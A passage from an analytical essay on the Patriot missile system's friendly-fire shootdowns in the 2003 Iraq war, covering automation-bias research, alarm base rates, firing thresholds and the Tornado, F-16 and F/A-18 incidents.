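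That second result looks much like a crew accepting a false label, but the students could see gauges that they knew were accurate. A Patriot crew's main evidence about a track came through the same system that had labelled it, so the crew might have had nothing equally trustworthy to check the label against. The experiment makes it plausible that crews would go along with a false alarm, but it can't show that a more sceptical crew would have found out the truth in time.

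A more recent experiment used a task closer to a Patriot crew's. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more.

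The survey respondents were members of the public with no radar and no incoming missile, and general knowledge of AI differs from experience with one weapon, so the result does not measure Patriot crews. It does suggest a risk in brief training, which can make people familiar enough with a system to rely on it before they have learned where it goes wrong.

The 1994 report describes one experiment on air defence. Adelman and colleagues (1993) gave operators in a simulated battle an interface that directed their attention to the most urgent tracks and let the computer handle more of the others. According to Hawley's summary, these operators had more time to examine urgent tracks, but they handled less urgent, still important tracks worse than operators without the aid. Help from a computer can therefore improve one part of an operator's work while making another worse. A friendly jet returning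 home would presumably count as less urgent unless the computer misidentified it as a missile.

### The danger of too little trust

Patriot was in Iraq and Kuwait to stop missiles, and crews who doubt the computer may fail to do that. Making crews doubt everything would make sense only if the sole aim were to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft.

The danger is greatest in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together. If ten short-range missiles arrived at once and a crew judged each in turn during the final thirty seconds, it would have three seconds per missile, and less after allowing for the flight time of its own interceptors. The computer can handle all ten. Even Hawley, a critic of automatic mode, warns that operators who trust the system too little in such an attack may hold it back when it should be left to operate automatically.

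Distrust is also hard to reverse. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which trust recovered slowly after automation had failed. If the failures followed a pattern, people went on distrusting the system until they understood the pattern and learned to work around it. Simply telling crews that Patriot makes mistakes could therefore have made them suspicious of real alarms as well as false ones.

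Hawley and colleagues draw on this research to recommend appropriate trust, rather than simply more or less of it. Operators should learn how reliable the system is, why it fails and in which situations. For Patriot, this might have meant teaching crews that the computer was dependable against a steep, fast Scud accompanied by a satellite warning, but much less so against a single descending track near a route used by friendly aircraft. The Army could have taught at least some of this before 2003, because its own tests had found the classification errors.

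Using automatic mode only against ballistic missiles and leaving aircraft to human judgment does not solve the problem. The batteries involved in the second shootdown were already in a mode of this kind. It protects friendly aircraft only when the computer correctly distinguishes missiles from everything else. When the computer wrongly reports a missile, the automatic process begins immediately, and the crew has only a few seconds to notice the error.

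## The missiles and aircraft of 2003, and what the ratio meant for an alarm

How much a crew should trust a missile alarm depends on how often the computer makes mistakes and how many real missiles there are compared with everything the computer might mistake for one. In the 2003 war there were very few missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights, so even a computer that was rarely wrong could have raised more false alarms than true ones.

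### The nine missiles that Patriot engaged

The Defense Science Board (2005) studied Patriot's performance in the war and published a short summary of its classified report. The board counted nine Iraqi tactical ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot had to defend, and crews fired at all nine. The board rated eight of the intercepts as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life.

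The Army's perfect record in 2003 needs checking because the claims made in 1991 were inflated. The dispute over those claims had led the Army to add data recorders to Patriot, but not all of them were running during the nine intercepts. Lieutenant General Joseph Cosumano, who headed the Army's missile defence command, told reporters that analysts had also used other data, including radar data from Navy Aegis ships, according to Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003). He announced the result before the Army had released the supporting data. But the meaning of an alarm depends less on whether the Patriot hit its target than on whether there was an Iraqi missile, and the other sensors make it fairly certain that there was one in at least eight of the nine cases.

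Iraq fired no Scuds. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, points out in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that crews faced Ababil-100s and al-Samoud-2s, which were slower and easier to hit than Scuds. The Defense Science Board partly agrees, but notes that their short range made them fairly demanding targets. Crews had about 90 seconds to detect and engage an Iraqi FROG-7 rocket, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

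*On Point*, an Army history of the campaign (Fontenot, Degen and Tohn, 2004), describes the first attack. At 12:24 on 20 March, Iraq launched an Ababil-100 from Basra at a camp that held 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. An American destroyer in the Gulf detected the launch and gave 90 seconds' warning, and a US battery destroyed the missile. Just over an hour later, another US battery destroyed a missile three miles from the land forces' headquarters in Kuwait, and pieces of metal fell on the roof.

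Fontenot and colleagues credit American units with all three intercepts on that first day. Neither the Defense Science Board nor the Army's public announcement breaks down the total of nine by nation. Kuwaiti forces also had upgraded Patriots, as Boese notes, so their crews may have fired at some of the other six. Some of the nine successes may therefore not be evidence about American crews or their training.

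### Missiles that Patriot did not engage

Published totals of Iraqi missile launches range from 15 to at least 23. US Central Command, which ran the war, gave Boese the lowest figure in April 2003. Lennox's *How Did the Patriot Perform?*, written for the defence publisher Jane's, counts 18 between 20 March and 4 April. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, gives 19. The highest total comes from a history of the war by the Army's air and missile defence command, as summarised by the Arms Control Association.

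| Source | Iraqi launches | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Boese, quoting Central Command | 15 | Nine missiles destroyed and six not fired at |
| Fontenot and colleagues | 17 | Tactical ballistic missile attacks |
| Lennox | 18 | 13 ballistic missiles or large rockets, five probable cruise missiles |
| U.S. Air Force | 19 | Surface-to-surface missiles |
| Arms Control Association, summarising the Army command | At least 23 | Ballistic and cruise missiles |

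Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the sources counted. Adding Lennox's five cruise missiles to the 17 ballistic missile attacks in the Army history gives 22, one short of the highest total. Central Command also gave its figures within weeks of the fighting, before the Army had finished its review.

The highest total for Iraqi launches, 23 missiles, led to a dispute over Patriot's perfect record. By that count, Patriot engaged nine missiles and left 14 alone. The Army command reported that four of the 14 were out of range and one exploded shortly after launch. It gave no official reason for leaving the other nine alone, though it implied that at least three were heading somewhere harmless. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality*, Samson argues that crews should have intercepted those nine missiles and calls the Army's claim of a perfect record "at best, a wild twisting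 of the facts".

Samson is right that "nine for nine" covers only the missiles that crews shot at, not all those Iraq launched. But a missile falling into the sea or empty desert doesn't need an interceptor. Lennox counts three of these, and Central Command said that crews held fire on six missiles because of where they would land. If the unexplained nine include Lennox's three and five cruise missiles, only one is left over. These totals come from different lists, and some of the cruise missiles may belong among those that were out of range, so the arithmetic can't show what happened to each missile. It does make it unlikely that nine ballistic missiles got past crews who should have stopped them.

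Patriot's failure to shoot down any of the cruise missiles is harder to excuse. Cruise missiles fly low, where radar has trouble following them, and crews can confuse them with aircraft. The Army command acknowledged that more such attacks might have forced it to change its tactics. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot had no assigned role against air threats in this war. A crew could therefore let a cruise missile through and still do its assigned job.

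A cruise missile poses the reverse of the problem in the shootdowns, because it is hostile but looks like an aircraft. A rule against firing on anything that flies like an aircraft would have protected friendly pilots, but also Iraq's cruise missiles.

### Sorties and batteries

The U.S. Air Force counted 41,404 sorties (flights by one aircraft) in the 720 hours from 19 March to 18 April. That is about 1,380 a day, or 57 an hour. Fighters flew nearly half of the sorties, tankers 22 per cent and transport aircraft 19 per cent. These shares come from adding up the Air Force's figures for each service and country.

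The total understates how many friendly aircraft were in the air because it leaves out special operations flights, Army helicopters and flights by coalition countries to protect their own airspace. Planners tried to organize friendly air traffic with about 1,200 corridors, zones and other airspace measures a day, and they changed the airspace order about twelve times a day. A crew that relied on an old copy of the order could have had the wrong corridors on its display.

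Counts of Patriot batteries vary too. The Defense Science Board gives up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four other countries, and elsewhere rounds the total to 60. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists 41 American and 13 coalition batteries in eight countries, or 54 in all. Fontenot and colleagues count 32 in Kuwait and four other Arab countries when the fighting began, plus others in Israel and Turkey. The counts probably cover different dates and countries. Using 54 instead of 60 would barely change the calculations that follow.

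### What "4,000-to-1" leaves out

The Defense Science Board describes the war as having a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". It compares about 41,000 sorties with nine engagements of ballistic missiles:

41,000 / 9 ≈ 4,556

The board evidently rounded down. Dividing by 23, the highest total for missiles launched, would still give a very lopsided ratio of about 1,800 to one.

Neither figure is the ratio of aircraft to missiles that any crew saw on its display. Many sorties never entered any Patriot radar's sector. A transport landing in Qatar would not appear on the display of a battery in northern Kuwait. But an aircraft that flew past several batteries could produce a track at each one, and another each time a radar lost it and found it again.

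The board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries "in the millions", presumably by multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 fire units, which gives 2.46 million. That would require every sortie to pass every battery, so the figure is better read as a rough upper limit on first sightings. If only one in a hundred of those pairings took place, batteries would still have had about 25,000 chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft.

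Coalition forces also fired 802 Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to the U.S. Air Force, and aircrews reported about 1,660 launches of Iraqi anti-aircraft missiles and rockets. The U.S. Army was firing its own ballistic missiles into Iraq, so a track could be a real ballistic missile and still be friendly, although its direction would normally show which side had fired it.

Some tracks did not correspond to any real missile or aircraft. One entry in the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB D Analysis of CURR Scud Incident List*, a review of wartime records from 1991, lists six missiles arriving over Riyadh on 20 January and Patriots destroying five. The reviewers found no verified Scud launch at that time and thought the batteries had probably fired at false targets, though they couldn't confirm it.

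The number of false tracks of this kind depends more on how long the radars run than on how many aircraft pass, so the ratio of sorties to missiles does not capture the risk. Sixty batteries operating for 720 hours each would accumulate 43,200 hours. If each battery produced one false missile every 10,000 hours on average, a crew could work for more than a year without seeing one, but the whole force would see about four in a month.

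### How many missile alarms would be true

Suppose that Patriot catches every real missile and mislabels a fraction *f* of friendly sorties as missiles. If there are *M* missiles and *N* friendly sorties, then:

share of alarms that are true = *M* / (*M* + *fN*)

If the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 1,000, then 41,000 sorties would produce 41 false alarms alongside nine true ones. Only 9 of the 50 alarms, or 18 per cent, would be true, so a crew that trusted every alarm would usually be wrong, even though the computer had handled 99.9 per cent of sorties correctly.

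In a training drill with ten missiles and ten aircraft, the same computer would produce ten true alarms and, on average, 0.01 false ones, so 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be true. A crew that ran a hundred such drills would probably see at most one false alarm. The crew could reasonably conclude that the computer could be trusted, but that conclusion would hold only for skies with a similar mix of missiles and aircraft.

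The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates. All of them are illustrations, since nobody has published Patriot's real rate.

| Sorties mislabelled as missiles | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | True alarms in the war | True alarms in the drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 96% | 99.999% |

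The drill figures barely change from row to row, but the wartime figures range from an almost worthless alarm to a very reliable one. A crew that drills with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft therefore can't tell from the drill which of these computers it has.

The likelihood that an alarm was true also changed from hour to hour, which a monthly average does not show. On 20 March, Iraq launched two missiles within 66 minutes. At the average rate, about 63 coalition sorties would have begun in that time. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an alarm then would have been about 97 per cent likely to be true. This period was picked out in hindsight, and the crews could not have known when it would begin. But a crew that had just received word of a launch had good reason to trust a missile symbol on its display, and much more reason than it would have had on a quiet night.

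### Ballistic and anti-radiation alarms

Crews are known to have fired at eleven targets that the computer had labelled as missiles. Nine were Iraqi missiles, and the other two were the Tornado and the F/A-18, both of which were destroyed. On that count, 82 per cent of the alarms were true, far better than the 18 per cent in the example.

Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. The rate of false alarms may have been much higher, because the count includes only alarms that ended in a launch, not those that a crew ignored or the computer relabeled in time. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which implies at least fifteen volleys for eleven known targets. The most likely explanation is that more than one battery fired at some targets, but the title alone doesn't rule out shots at targets that didn't exist.

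The total of 82 per cent also combines two very different labels:

| Label on the engaged track | Engagements | Real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical ballistic missile | 10 | 9 |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 |

The computer's record on ballistic missiles looks good, but its record on anti-radiation missiles is a single mistake, and one case is too few to calculate a rate. Even if 95 per cent of such alarms were normally true, the first would have a one in twenty chance of being false.

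Iraq's known forces gave more reason to doubt an alarm for an anti-radiation missile. Such a missile normally needs an aircraft to launch it. Iraq still had about 325 combat aircraft on paper, but the U.S. Air Force rated the capability of Iraqi aviation as low, and Fontenot and colleagues write that Iraq had fielded no significant air force since its defeat in 1991. The Ministry of Defence thought the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Its public summary doesn't describe that threat or list any anti-radiation missiles that Iraq had.

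Suppose crews had expected one real anti-radiation missile during the whole war, which is a generous assumption. If the computer mislabelled one friendly sortie in 10,000 as an anti-radiation missile, there would be about four false alarms for the one true alarm, and only 20 per cent of alarms would be true. With nine real ballistic missiles and the same error rate, 69 per cent of ballistic missile alarms would be true. A crew could therefore have good reason to believe a ballistic missile label and doubt an anti-radiation missile label, even if the computer's error rate was the same for both.

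### When it makes sense to fire on a weak alarm

A crew might be right to fire even when an alarm is unlikely to be true. If the missile would kill hundreds of people, a small chance of stopping it might be worth a grave risk to a friendly aircraft.

Call the loss from hitting a friend *L_f*, the loss from letting a missile through *L_m*, and the probability that the track is hostile *p*. Firing risks an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *L_f*, and holding fire risks *p* × *L_m*. Firing is the better choice when the second number is larger, which happens when:

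*p* > *L_f* / (*L_f* + *L_m*)

If shooting down a friendly aircraft would be as bad as letting a missile through, the crew should fire when the track is more likely hostile than not. The worse the missile's effects would be, the less certainty the crew needs.

If only deaths are counted, wrongly shooting down a Tornado would cause two, because it carries two people. If an ordinary missile that got through would kill three people on average, the threshold for firing would be 2 / (2 + 3), or 40 per cent, so a crew whose alarms were true 18 per cent of the time should hold its fire. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the missile carries a chemical warhead that would kill 200 people, the average loss from letting it through rises to 22.7 deaths and the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, so the same crew should fire.

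Commanders in March 2003 took the chemical threat seriously. *Iraq launches missiles into Kuwait* (Garamone, 2003) reported on the day the first missiles came down that officials could not tell whether they carried chemical or biological agents. At the land forces' headquarters in Kuwait, the commanding general told everyone to put on masks and then carried on with the briefing. Masks reduce the number of people a chemical warhead would kill, so the threshold should be somewhat higher when the target is well protected.

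The fear of chemical weapons made firing on weak evidence easier to justify, and it also left crews less time to gather better evidence. According to the Defense Science Board, the coalition wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude because they might carry chemical warheads. To hit a missile high up, a crew has to launch early.

However, no commander would accept the results of applying the rule to every alarm. In the example with one error per 1,000 sorties, a crew that fired at all 50 alarms would shoot down 41 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles. Coalition forces lost 20 manned aircraft to all causes during the month. If Patriot alone had destroyed twice that number, pilots would have refused to fly near it, or commanders would have switched it off. The harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft therefore extends beyond the people aboard, and it grows with each mistake.

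Self-defence against an anti-radiation missile requires a different calculation. The missile is aimed at a radar, and there is no reason to expect it to carry a chemical warhead. If it would kill one member of the battery on average, then, counting deaths alone, the threshold for firing at a possible Tornado would be 2 / (2 + 1), or 67 per cent.

Losing the radar could also leave troops exposed to the next ballistic missile, which might carry a chemical warhead. If there were a one-in-fifty chance that a missile would get through the gap and cause 22.7 deaths, the average used earlier, the threshold would fall only to about 58 per cent. An alarm with a 20 per cent chance of being true would still be far below it. These numbers are invented, and a commander who thought a missile attack was about to begin could reasonably choose others. But anyone who cites the chemical threat to justify firing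 in self-defence has to show that the gap would be dangerous enough to bring the threshold down to the alarm's chance of being true.

The formula also assumes that the crew must choose between firing now and doing nothing. In the Tornado case, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the Ministry of Defence thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A crew can also switch off its radar for a while if the target may be an anti-radiation missile. Waiting and switching off the radar both have drawbacks, but neither kills the crew of a friendly aircraft.

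However, the rules of engagement let crews fire in self-defence without asking permission, so they faced the fewest outside checks when acting on the more doubtful label. Fear for their own lives would also have made it hard to weigh the two losses calmly.

A war with many more missiles would make alarms more reliable, but it wouldn't make friendly aircraft safer. The US Army's air defence command engaged 125 ballistic missiles in the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1400 Iranian Missiles And Drones In Epic Fury*. If 125 true alarms came with the same 41 false ones, 75 per cent of alarms would be true. The computer would still have labelled 41 friendly aircraft as missiles, and crews would have better reason to shoot at them. Friendly fire does happen in such wars. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, early in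 the war with Iran, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026), which doesn't give the cause.

### Whether a better classifier would make the ratio irrelevant

A ballistic missile and a jet move so differently that a good computer should hardly ever confuse them. Mathematically, a low enough error rate would make the number of aircraft in the sky unimportant, and the last row of the table of error rates already comes close to that. For 99 per cent of alarms to be true in a war like that of 2003, the computer could mislabel no more than about one sortie in 450,000.

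It may have been possible for Patriot to distinguish ballistic missiles from aircraft. Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told Boese that Patriot's radar was excellent and ought to be able to tell an aircraft from a missile, but he was less sure that the software used the radar's information properly. Anti-radiation missiles are harder to distinguish from aircraft, since a landing aircraft can move like one.

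Even a very good computer's accuracy would have been hard to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that errors are rarer than one in 450,000, testers would need about 1.35 million independent flights without a mistake, 33 times the number of sorties in the whole war. Engineers could get some of the evidence by replaying recorded radar tracks through the software, but the military's exercises were far too small to provide the rest, and they had already revealed mistakes. Crews in 2003 had no grounds for assuming that the error rate was low enough to ignore.

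An average error rate can also mislead, because errors are not spread evenly over all flights. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning to its base when its descent met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Other aircraft on the same approach might have met them too if they had failed to answer the IFF radio query. A computer could classify almost all of 41,000 sorties correctly and still be dangerous to aircraft with faulty IFF landing at one particular airfield.

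An aircraft causes a false alarm only if it gives no valid reply to the radio query and the computer mistakes its flight path for a missile's. If one sortie in 20 gives no valid reply, and the computer mistakes one in 500 of those aircraft for a missile, one sortie in 10,000 will produce a false alarm. Halving either rate would halve the false alarms. According to the Defense Science Board, Mode 4, the encrypted query, "performed very poorly" in the war, so that part of the protection was weak.

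A second sensor could have helped even more. If Patriot and a ship's radar each mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million sorties. With 41,000 sorties, more than 99 per cent of the alarms raised by both sensors would be for real missiles.

The destroyer's warning on 20 March shows that crews sometimes had this kind of help, but they could not count on it. In *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an information paper on the war's lessons for Army air defence, Douglas (2003) thought it probable that only Patriot would detect the short-range missiles threatening Kuwait. The paper also lists failures to receive early warning over two of the networks that should have carried it. If other sensors often miss real missiles, the lack of a warning from them is only weak evidence that an alarm is false. A crew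 could therefore be right to doubt its display and still have no quick way to find out what was in the air.

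## The three friendly-fire incidents, step by step

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait had a display that showed a missile and few ways to check whether it was right. Over the next eleven days, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar and Patriots shot down an American F/A-18. The Defense Science Board reviewed all three incidents and warned that the data were often too limited to determine exactly what had failed.

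### The Tornado over Kuwait

Tornado ZG710, a Royal Air Force jet with a pilot and a navigator, was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was the second of a pair and part of a larger group of coalition aircraft. A Patriot missile hit it at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates appear in accounts of the incident. The aircraft was at 17,938 feet and had just begun its descent.

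The aircraft's IFF had seemed to work. According to the Ministry of Defence, ground crew checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British air defence unit that regularly queried departing aircraft logged no fault. The navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. Yet the British board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It thought a failed power supply was the most likely reason, and learned that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew would have needed to know that theirs had failed.

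Riggs (2004), a journalist who travelled with a Patriot battalion, said in the Dallas television report *Blue On Blue* that another Patriot battery first heard that the dead airmen were to blame. The British board considered whether the navigator had switched off the IFF, by accident or on purpose, and concluded that he had not.

The battery's communications suite was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery that had the proper voice and data links. This left them without the wider picture of the airspace. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded, although all coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1. The board suspected that the weak link to the battalion had made the codes harder to get.

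The engagement then went as follows:

1. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the radar tracked the Tornado.
2. The Tornado started down towards its base. Its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed one coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent an IFF query. Its Mode 4 equipment was working, but no answer came.
4. The rules of engagement allowed self-defence against such a missile, and the crew launched.
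5. The Patriot hit the Tornado and killed both men instantly. Neither had tried to eject.

It is unclear what the crew saw before the missile symbol appeared. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, includes a timeline of the aircraft's and battery's actions that places the first detection at the Tornado's return to Kuwaiti airspace, before the descent. The timeline is approximate and based on the British summary, which gives no time for the detection. If the crew had been following an aircraft for some minutes, its sudden change to a missile symbol might have made them suspicious, but they had no such clue if the missile symbol was the first thing they noticed.

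The British summary doesn't give the firing mode either. It describes a crew that had to decide whether to engage and then launched, which suggests semi-automatic operation. But Hawley writes that the standby order after this incident let batteries stay in automatic mode, so automatic operation must already have been common. Whichever mode the crew used, the launchers must have been at "ready".

### One minute or ten seconds

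The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the American policy group ARI, puts the time from detecting the target to hitting it at less than ten seconds. ARI concludes that the operator was nominally in control but in practice a witness.

The shorter figure is hard to accept as stated. A jet at 17,938 feet is above the horizon of a radar on flat ground out to about 300 kilometres, so the battery could have detected it early. The ten seconds would also have to include the missile's flight. Even if the missile launched at the moment of detection and averaged one kilometre per second, it could have travelled only ten kilometres. Perhaps the figure originally described a shorter part of the engagement, such as the time between the crew's decision and the impact.

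The British board had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its estimate of one minute is the better supported of the two. A minute is not long for a crew whose questions to the battalion had to go through another battery's radio, but it made waiting a real option, which ten seconds would hardly have done.

### The British board's eight contributory factors

The board named the Patriot missile as the immediate cause of the loss and listed eight contributory factors, without ranking them.

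| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles | They covered missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a Tornado starting its descent |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as a missile |
| Firing doctrine and crew training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms or to Iraq's own weapons |
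| Autonomous operation | The crew lacked the wider air picture, which would have made it more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead IFF |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault unknown to the airmen; a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the label and the launch |
| Aircraft routing and airspace control | The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach |
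| Orders and instructions | The guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

Three of the eight concern the Patriot system's rules and crew training. The others include mistakes by people who never saw the track, such as the planners who wrote the return procedures.

The board held that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either. The codes could have saved it only if the fault affected Mode 4 alone. The board called a power failure only the most likely explanation, so it had some reason to keep the codes on its list, but they probably mattered less here than they would for most aircraft with a Mode 4 fault.

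Official statements in May 2004 gave shorter and differing lists of causes. Caplin (2004), the British junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and mentioned the IFF failure, the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder, the part of the IFF that replies. Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

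The Patriot system mistook the Tornado for a missile only because its classification criteria were loose and the aircraft's transponder was silent. Central Command's version makes the accident sound like a fault in the aircraft alone.

Accounts differ on how the Patriot display labeled the Tornado. Army sources told Riggs that it showed the jet as a cruise missile, but according to another passage of Riggs's report, both downed jets appeared as ballistic missiles. The British board found that the Tornado was labeled an anti-radiation missile. This is much more credible, because the board could read the crew's statements and the Army's own researchers repeat its finding.

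The crew read the symbol, sent the query, applied the self-defence rule and fired in time, as it had been trained to do. Its training had not prepared it to ask whether an anti-radiation missile was plausible over Kuwait, on the approach to a coalition air base. There is also no sign that crews had practised making that judgment with most of their communications missing.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

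The next day, 24 March, an American F-16 fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. A Central Command spokesman said the battery's radar had locked on to the jet and that the missile had damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt.

Dewitte (2003) reported in *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*, the day after the incident, that the aircraft was an F-16CJ on its way to a mission near Baghdad. StrategyPage adds that the F-16 was looking for Iraqi air defences. Its pilot would therefore have been alert for the kind of signal that a Patriot radar sends out.

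Combat aircraft carry a receiver that detects radar signals and warns the pilot when a radar appears to be tracking the aircraft. In this case it evidently warned of a ground radar, but it is less clear whether it also identified the type. Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, who thought the pilot was right to fire, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a missile system's radar was tracking the jet but may not have known it was a Patriot. The Defense Science Board likewise describes the target as a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

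Other pilots had received the same kind of warning and held their fire. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that more than a few aircrews had found Patriot radars locked on to them. They dropped chaff (strips of material that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and asked the airborne control aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. Trench Art also says that Air Force pilots were losing patience with Patriot crews. That doesn't show that this pilot knew whose radar it was, though it might raise doubts about the shot.

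It is also uncertain whether the F-16 was in real danger. The Los Angeles Times writes that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, but Patriot's radar also tracks aircraft that the crew has no intention of shooting down. The aircrews whose experiences Lambeth collected came home, which also suggests that tracking did not always lead to firing. A pilot could not easily tell from the cockpit whether a battery was about to fire, and a Patriot had just shot down the Tornado.

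Sources give two explanations for why nobody was hurt. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) cites an unnamed defence official who said that the radar stood some distance from the main battery. StrategyPage claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launchers on automatic. Both may be true, but the distance is enough to explain the lack of injuries, because a Patriot radar has no crew inside. None of the other accounts here supports StrategyPage's story. If it is correct, nobody was at the console to stop a launch, and only the software's treatment of the F-16 kept the battery from firing first.

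Central Command said it would investigate to find changes in procedure that would protect both pilots and Patriot crews. The Defense Science Board later heard a briefing on an Air Force friendly-fire investigation, probably about this case, but the board's summary has only one sentence on the incident.

The pilot's decision resembled that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. In both cases, an instrument indicated a threat to the lives of those who fired, the rules presumably allowed self-defence, and the source of the threat turned out to be friendly. This time an anti-radiation missile really was heading for a Patriot battery, as the crew in the Tornado incident had believed. The missile was American, and none of these accounts mentions a Patriot being launched against it.

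Crew training matters least in this incident. Drills taught operators to follow and identify a track. A crew that practised mainly on simulated tracks, without a real pilot, had little chance to learn how its radar appeared from a cockpit or how a pilot might respond. And if the crew was sheltering from mortars, it had no steps to carry out.

### Standby and ready

The second look that commanders wanted after the Tornado depended on keeping launchers at standby. What happened when a launcher came back to "ready" varied with the firing mode:

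| Firing mode | Launchers at standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch once an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch; the target stays in the queue | Launch unless an operator stops it |

In the left-hand column, the two modes look the same because nothing fires in either. An officer who has forgotten which mode is in use therefore sees no sign of it while the battery is at standby. The difference appears only when the launchers are brought out of standby, and missiles may already be launching by then.

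The procedure gave people a chance to check again, but in automatic mode they had to finish checking before giving an order that sounds preliminary.

It is uncertain how widely units adopted this procedure. In 2017 Hawley dated it to the period between the two shootdowns and attributed it to commanders. In an earlier Armed Forces Journal account, Hawley wrote that it became standard practice in some units after the shootdowns and that the crews wanted the second look. Hawley uses "apparently" in both versions, so the motive is an inference. In the later version, Hawley explicitly says the procedure was in force when the F/A-18 was shot down. If so, it was less than eleven days old.

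### False tracks before the F/A-18

Riggs identifies the battery that fired as Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which was protecting an Army helicopter base near Najaf. Riggs and two colleagues had lived with the battalion before the invasion but had left Echo by the night of the shootdown. The report therefore describes the preceding weeks firsthand but relies on unnamed Army sources for the shootdown itself.

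In Kuwait the journalists repeatedly saw missiles that did not exist appear on the displays. Once, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching what seemed to be an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Officers reported the false tracks to higher command daily, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon.

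Riggs says there were hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, which the Army's public report on Patriot's performance did not mention. If there were only 200, and each of the 23 Iraqi missiles in the highest official count produced one true track, about one missile track in ten would have been real. This is a crude estimate because several batteries could see the same missile. But the share is far lower than in the record of shots fired, where nine of ten ballistic missile labels were right.

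These soldiers did not trust the computer blindly, whatever their doctrine told them. They had spent weeks trying to learn how false tracks differed from real ones. After the first Iraqi missile of the war, a soldier in the battery that shot it down said he had at first wondered whether it was real. But the crews had no reliable way to tell, and they couldn't practise on false tracks because Raytheon's trainer on site could not make the system reproduce them.

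### The night of the shootdown

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala. Most accounts date the shootdown to 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-editable entry, puts it at 00:45 local time on 3 April, which was still the evening of 2 April GMT.

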